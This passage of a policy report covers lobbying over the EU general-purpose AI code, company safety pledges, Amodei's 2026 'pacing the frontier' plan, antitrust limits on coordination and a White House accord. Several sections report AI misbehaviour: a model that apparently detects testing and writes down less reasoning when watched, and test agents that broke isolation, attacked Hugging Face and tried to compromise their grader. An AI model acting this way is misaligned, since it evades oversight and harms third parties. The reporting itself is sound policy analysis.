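Model providers could join the working groups like everyone else, but they also met the chairs in workshops of their own. The first took place three weeks before the other participants saw a draft, and the chairs listed the providers' responses among the inputs to that draft.

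Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 American companies on the workshops' reported invitation list, nearly half the total. That implies a little over 30 companies, or about one in twelve of the nearly 400 organisations in the drafting. The other organisations had far less contact with the chairs. In working group meetings they could not unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions beforehand on an online platform where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said participants could otherwise react only with emojis. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

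Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but participants had no vote on the text, so numbers mattered less than access to the people writing it.

Differences in staff and money made the imbalance worse. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process, often with little notice of new documents. The digital industry spends more than €150 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to research by the same two campaign groups cited in Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. Some organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although they knew their presence made the process look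 more legitimate.

The Commission denied the charge, and its spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the provider workshops as an addition to the meetings open to everyone. The official reason for the workshops is that the code is mainly addressed to providers (European Commission, 2024, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*).

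A better defence is that the drafters needed the providers' technical knowledge. Nobody outside a company knows as much about how it trains its models, which tests it can run in a few weeks or what a safeguard costs. That would justify asking providers for evidence, but not keeping their answers from everyone else. Companies' greater knowledge also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge what they say, a problem that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described in the United States. The Commission promised to send all participants high-level minutes of the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived.

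More seriously, Nemitz and Oueslati allege that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text towards the end of the process. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, so he may have been well informed, but the article gives no source for the allegation. If it is right, those companies could object to wording that other participants could no longer see.

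The two campaign groups also complained to the EU Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process, according to Euronews (2025). The lead firm, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant to French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democratic representation.

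### Three provisions from first draft to last

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had little detail, so later versions were likely to be more specific. Its treatment of outside testing, systemic risks and publication is still a baseline for comparison with the final safety chapter.

| Provision | First draft | Final text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
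| External evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | Independent testing, with set conditions and two exceptions | More precise and probably stronger |
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Four | Narrower |
| Public disclosure | Publish safety frameworks and reports, with redactions | Publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Weaker |

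#### External evaluation

In the final version, evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. Companies must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

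One exception to outside testing covers a model that is no riskier than an earlier one and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify. The other covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that few evaluators would accept. Even with both exceptions, the code is stricter on outside testing than SB 53, which does not require it.

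#### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft added a weaker category of risks for companies to consider. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be moved to that category, and the third draft moved it. In the final text, discrimination is one of many examples that companies must consider when they make their own list of possible risks, but they can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model.

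The final code also no longer lists automated AI research as a separate risk. It mentions such research as a possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control includes AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. Three of the four remaining risks are the ones closest to catastrophe, while the fourth, manipulation, covers a wider range of harm.

#### Disclosure

The first draft let companies redact commercial secrets only if revealing them would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The final version drops that balancing test and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from their summaries. The AI Office still sees the whole safety framework within five business days of the company approving it, but the public depends on a summary that the company may not have to publish. SB 53 gives the public more access because it requires large developers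 to publish their safety plans.

A wider change also made the code harder to enforce. The chairs had planned to add performance indicators to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments. They dropped the indicators in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect any in the final version, but said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

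### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The evidence is strongest for discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states, which shared responsibility for approving the code. Both companies asked for the same change in identical wording, which suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source. This is stronger evidence than the similarity between the Chamber of Commerce's letter and Newsom's veto message, because the request concerned one item on a list and the drafters moved that item as requested in the next draft.

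It still doesn't prove that the papers caused the change. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The drafters could have moved discrimination off the list for that legal reason, without hearing from Google. But the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not require this. A statement on the final chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not specify which of them led to this change.

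The weaker disclosure rule has another possible explanation. The chairs already asked in the first draft whether publication might increase some risks and how much of a burden it would be. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents to the authorities but has no provision on publishing safety reports, so the companies' argument that the code went beyond the Act had merit on this point.

Someone at a non-profit who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but much less than it resisted the copyright provisions. Those provisions softened between the second and third drafts, when a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it. If companies won the most concessions where they lobbied hardest, that is some evidence that lobbying worked,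 but two provisions are too few to show a pattern.

Companies could also influence the drafters by suggesting they might not sign. A voluntary code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and both Meta and Google cast doubt on their participation before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. But the Commission could have made the code generally valid across the EU without any company's consent.

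The change on discrimination meets only part of Wei and colleagues' test for capture. The lobby papers document a channel of influence, but it is less clear that the result harmed the public. A shorter list could help companies and regulators focus on catastrophic risks. People who might be harmed by a biased system would reasonably disagree.

### Who signed and who refused

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies whose models are unlikely to count as systemic risks, so the safety chapter adds little to their obligations. xAI signed only that chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Industry resistance was fiercest to the copyright chapter, which xAI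 did not sign.

Meta did not sign the code. In early 2025 its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati say it refused outright that February, months before the text was final. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called the code "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. It also said publicly that the requirements went beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft made much the same argument in private and then signed, so Meta's stated reasons do not explain why it was the only one of these companies to refuse.

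Meta's business may explain more about its refusal to sign. In 2025 Meta was a leading open-weight developer, so it had reason to fear duties that continue after a model's release. But Mistral, which also releases open-weight models, signed. Meta also earned most of its money from advertising, so it may have had less use than Amazon, Google or Microsoft for a signature that reassures business customers. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that American companies used refusal to show support for a US government hostile to European digital rules.

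The companies with the most to lose generally signed the code. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on frontier models, so a serious limit on those models would hurt them more than Meta, which refused to sign. They signed because the Act applied to them anyway and signing was probably the cheaper way to comply. The signature can also be useful outside the EU. OpenAI, for example, asked California to accept it as proof of compliance with state law. Companies' concentrated interests were clearer in the bargaining over the text than in the final decision to sign.

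Apple was reportedly on the invitation list for the provider workshops but has not signed the code, and neither have the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Because the code has no deadline for signing, a company's absence from the list does not necessarily mean it has refused.

### The campaign for delay

Some opponents wanted more time as well as a weaker text. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticising the code and, according to Bloomberg, pushed to pause the AI Act's implementation. Earlier that year the Commission had abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised that the code would create no "extra burden".

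In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on AI, data protection and online privacy. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with the industry's lobbying positions. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) examines eight major changes and finds that seven closely matched what large technology companies and their associations had asked for.

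A match of seven out of eight is striking, but it has the same weakness as the evidence on discrimination. The two groups chose which changes to compare, and officials may have had their own reasons for making them. For example, the Commission justified the delay to the AI Act partly by the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed in order to comply.

The AI part of the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

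The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems but left the timetable for the general-purpose duties unchanged. Frontier developers that also sell high-risk systems gained from the delay, but so did thousands of ordinary businesses. The concessions in the code mattered more for frontier safety than the Omnibus did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules for new models since 2 August 2026, and can do so for older models from 2 August 2027 (Portugal Global, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The extra year matters less than it would for most products, because developers replace their leading models often.

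Five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, its web page on the code mentioned no investigation or fine. That is too soon to judge the regulator, and its first steps would probably be confidential requests for information. A dispute with Meta would be an early test, because the AI Office would have to decide whether methods outside the code were good enough. If it accepted methods much weaker than the code's, other companies would have less reason to remain signatories.

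The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Its decisions on seemingly small matters, such as how much access an evaluator needs, could settle what the text left vague. Civil society groups cannot join as signatories because they do not develop models. Their role in interpreting the code is smaller than the limited role they had in writing it.

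### The standards that may replace the code

The code is meant to serve until Europe has harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. These standards are technical rules from the European standards bodies that companies can follow to show they comply with a law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Act, like other product safety laws, relies heavily on them.

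A joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards. Its members come largely from industry, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Academics and civil society groups can take part, but few do, often because they lack the money or don't know they can. Independent chairs decided on the wording of the code, whereas people from the industry draft much of the standards. The Commission can write binding specifications of its own only if the committee's process fails.

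## Company pledges and the 2026 proposal to slow down together

Europe's code of practice is backed by a law that applies to AI companies whether or not they sign the code, while American developers have more often made promises that no law backs. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included promises to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways to label AI-generated content. A year later, 16 companies had made the commitments.

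At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed a stricter pledge. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic welcomed the pledges in a statement on the follow-up summit in Paris, but said governments needed to enforce transparency about the companies' plans.

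### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

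A company can score low without having broken its word. It might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company kept its promise, and one that spends heavily on doing so gets no more credit than one that ignores its promise.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with them. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular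 risk reports.

The company reasoned that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused. Its rivals would continue, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. That developer would be like the firm in the earlier two-company example that earns nothing because it alone is careful.

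The argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it, because each can point to a rival it considers less careful and decide for itself whether its own lead is "significant". By September 2026, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race. If he was right, competition was a weaker excuse for Anthropic not to pause than it had been in February, unless Anthropic judged its lead too small to be significant.

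OpenAI had already adopted a similar escape clause. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies have such clauses, one careless release can lead them all to relax their requirements, so each company's pledge depends on how its least careful rival behaves.

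Companies do sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on its Astra model. Rodriguez calls this an expensive and admirable decision, but adds that the pause didn't settle whether the model was safe. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company can accept a pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident much more easily than one that lasts until a safety problem is solved.

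### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

The incident that led to that pause happened in July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models on hacking tasks. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

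Later that month, employees of several frontier developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI itself backed the letter but placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

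OpenAI's leaders soon sounded more urgent. Chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher there, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

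On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan for such a slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to control them. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

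Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control from them, whereas he thought they could learn much more from current models. He estimated that if companies had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models became critically capable, they could greatly reduce the risk. He was not proposing to halt training, and he said progress would "still seem fast".

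### The three steps

In the first step, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Amodei considered such access the key to verifying any later promise about the speed of development, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

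In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to Holland & Knight, these limits could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thought regulating all American frontier developers would work best, because it would also reach companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

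The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, above all with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead through chip export controls and tighter security. The New Indian Express points out that the country would then have to slow down while pulling further ahead of China. The two aims are compatible only if the controls slow China more than the agreement slows American companies, and in that case China would have little reason to join.

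### Who agreed, and to what

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, he also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, and ETV Bharat reported a few days later that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

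The supporters had agreed to different things. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the first step and the general aim. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that was already being withheld.

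The two governments whose support the plan most needed were hostile to it. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called fear of AI a hoax. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from global AI governance.

### What "pacing" left undefined

Amodei did not specify what pace would be too fast. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". Without a way to measure it, two companies that are racing each other can both claim to be pacing themselves.

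Computing power would be easier to count, but a company could obey a limit on it and still advance quickly by finding more efficient training methods. Amodei conceded that limits on such inputs might be "gameable". A speed limit on self-improvement is even harder to check, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. That is a strong reason to put evaluators inside the companies, and a reason to doubt that the third step could work without inspectors in Chinese data centres.

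Amodei's proposal also had no trigger and no penalty. *Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, does describe a trigger. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would have to pause certain work. Other developers would be told of the result and pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. The scheme depends on tests that models cannot recognise as tests, which looked easier before Astra. But a failed test is a definite event, whereas under Amodei's proposal companies could argue indefinitely about whether it was time to slow down.

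### OpenAI's call for national rules

Three days before the essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The company had been moving in this direction for months. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses. That same week, Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill.

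Anthropic's promise failed because it depended on trust, which a mandatory rule with an outside penalty would make unnecessary. But a company loses little by asking for such a rule while Congress is unlikely to pass one. OpenAI also favoured federal regulation in 2024, when it was arguing against SB 1047.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Until such a law existed, the companies would have to agree among themselves, and American competition law limits agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their actual effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

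AI developers compete largely by offering more capable models. If the leading developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would get less capable models than competition would have produced, much as they would get fewer cars if carmakers agreed to limit production. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a deal as a limit on output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that is per se illegal.

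In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The Court rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The safety argument for a pacing agreement is stronger, because several developers have already lost control of AI agents, but the precedent makes it risky to rely on good intentions.

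Much safety work is already lawful. The table ranks common activities roughly by legal risk, based on Holland & Knight and an analysis published by Mondaq.

| Activity | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| One company slows its own work | Lawful |
| Companies share attack signatures, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, costs and plans |
| Companies test models or do safety research together | Usually judged under the rule of reason, with some protection in statute |
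| Companies discuss release dates or spending on training | Risky |
| Companies agree to slow the growth of capabilities | Most risky, and possibly illegal per se |

The second row follows a policy on sharing information about cyberattacks that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 2014. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned arrangement, through a procedure called a business review. Even after a favourable answer, a state or a private company can still sue.

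### The waiver and its critics

Amodei wanted government help with the riskier forms of coordination. In a footnote he mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", and elsewhere a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for competing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Permission to discuss limits would not let developers adopt them together, so the waiver would be enough only if the government then imposed the limits itself.

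Competition officials from both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use both to keep out challengers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

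Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the antitrust division in September 2026, agreed that existing law left room for safety work. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar position in November. They opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said competition agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, because they have no expertise in doing so and might soon be asked to weigh other social goals too.

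Kanter and Khan are right about most of what the companies do for safety, including joint testing and warnings about attacks. But Kanter and Khan do not solve the problem of a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too. Kanter advises companies to act alone, but Anthropic had stopped promising to do that in February. Liability for defective products would give every developer a reason to take more care, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done.

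Even so, a statute could solve the companies' problem without an exemption, because each company would be following a legal limit and would not need an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such a statute, since American law generally protects joint petitions to the government. An exemption would be most useful in the months or years before a law passed, when the public would also have the least control over what the companies agreed to.

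### Does pacing protect the leading companies?

Critics on the left and right shared Ferguson's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race between unregulated companies was likely to lead to bad outcomes, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had barely managed two profitable quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

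The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* lists several ways the leading companies could gain. Established companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. The leaders could also spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them, which matters to OpenAI because its losses were still growing. A deal with China might also restrain the cheap Chinese open models that undercut American prices.

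The magazine compares embedded evaluators to the railways' published rates, which helped cartel members catch anyone offering secret discounts. The comparison is unfair to the evaluators' purpose, but any system that lets rivals verify a safety limit could also help them enforce a commercial one. That danger would be smaller if the evaluators reported to a public body and told the other companies only whether a developer had kept to the limit.

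Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between the parts of the plan. Anthropic loses money, secrecy and managerial freedom by admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals do, so the newspaper considers that promise credible. The other two steps would also bind competitors, and the newspaper says "cartel" is the normal word for what the companies were proposing.

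A leading developer gives up its advantage if it waits for its rivals, as in the pacing model, but keeps it if all developers follow the same speed limit. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like a shared speed limit than a promise to wait. Because he set no date or number, the proposal required little of Anthropic before its share sale.

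The safety case doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. The Hugging Face attack happened, similar but less severe incidents occurred at Anthropic, and both companies were making more capable systems. Il Foglio replies that better containment, faster incident reports and full liability for negligence would be enough to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test. That may be true of the July incident, but it is less convincing for systems that can find weaknesses their developers have missed, which were Amodei's main worry.

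The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open model, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its questions about hacking. A limit that removed such open models could have left the victim with fewer defences, but their lack of safeguards also makes them more useful to attackers.

A pacing agreement could both reduce the risk of disaster and protect the leading companies, just as bans on Sunday alcohol sales served both Baptists and bootleggers. The charge of protectionism is most persuasive against a private agreement under an antitrust exemption, because the companies could set the limit to suit themselves. It is much less persuasive against a law that exempts smaller developers, lets an independent body set the threshold, and expires unless legislators renew it.

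### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

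The one-page text has four layers of "controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
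2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A developer could therefore satisfy the third layer with a lenient auditor and an easy test.

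The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work.

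Other laws could still make some of these promises enforceable. California could fine a large developer under SB 53 if it wrote the accord's commitments into its safety plan and then broke them. Lawsuits are another possibility. OpenAI already faced a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale.

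Opponents blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on the same day as the accord. A new set of signed promises makes it easier to argue that a law can wait, though the timing doesn't prove that the accord helped stop the bill. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

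### What the signatories had asked for and what they signed

| Subject | Requests earlier in 2026 | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Amodei and Altman promised continuing, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Speed of development | Amodei wanted limits on the rate of progress; Altman agreed on the need to pace | No limit |
| Safety standards | Amodei wanted common standards, with government support where needed | Meetings to establish standards, with no deadline |
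| Binding rules | Amodei wanted regulation of all American frontier developers; OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later |
| Antitrust | Amodei wanted a narrow waiver | No waiver |
| China | Amodei wanted international coordination | No provision |

The accord is closest to the position of the signatories who wanted the fewest commitments. Zuckerberg had not supported a slowdown, and Huang said after the meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". When every party must consent, the party least willing to accept a duty can keep it out of the text. The president also had to consent, and he had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier.

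The companies that had asked for more gave up little by signing the accord, because they can still do more or lobby for a law. The accord also got Meta and xAI to promise an outside assessment. Zuckerberg called the text "a start", while Amodei said ways of dealing with AI's risks were "still under discussion".

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord doesn't change that race, because a signatory can carry out all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it can.

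### A more specific proposal in November

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he said it had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

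The sequel shifted the emphasis from an agreement among companies to legislation, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem. It also made the speed limit easier to define by focusing on a rule against AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, rather than a limit on progress in general. But regulators would still need to decide how much human involvement is enough. Anthropic would have a direct interest in that decision because its models already do much of its programming.

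The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found even this too weak. He argued that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by trying to stay ahead, and that the safety practices it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate". He also noted that Amodei regarded the five elements as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws. Amodei's opposition to preemption separates him from the trade associations that wanted a single set of federal rules, and it gives Congress one less reason to offer the industry preemption in exchange for a safety law.

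## What industries did in the ozone, chemical and biological weapons agreements

Amodei's plan depends on governments agreeing to limits that bind companies in rival countries. Governments have tried this before with other industries that had a lot to lose. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-damaging chemicals, resisted limits on them for more than a decade and then backed a treaty to restrict them. American chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drug companies objected to similar inspections for biological weapons, and in 2001 the United States rejected the agreement that would have introduced them.

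### DuPont's decade of opposition

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam insulation, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

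DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which was written with help from company officials. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and helped pay for the research. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

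Some of the CFC makers' customers stopped using the chemicals before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies followed. Federal rules ended most aerosol uses by 1978. European governments refused to do the same, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and its domestic rivals lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with too much factory capacity, so inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than ten years.

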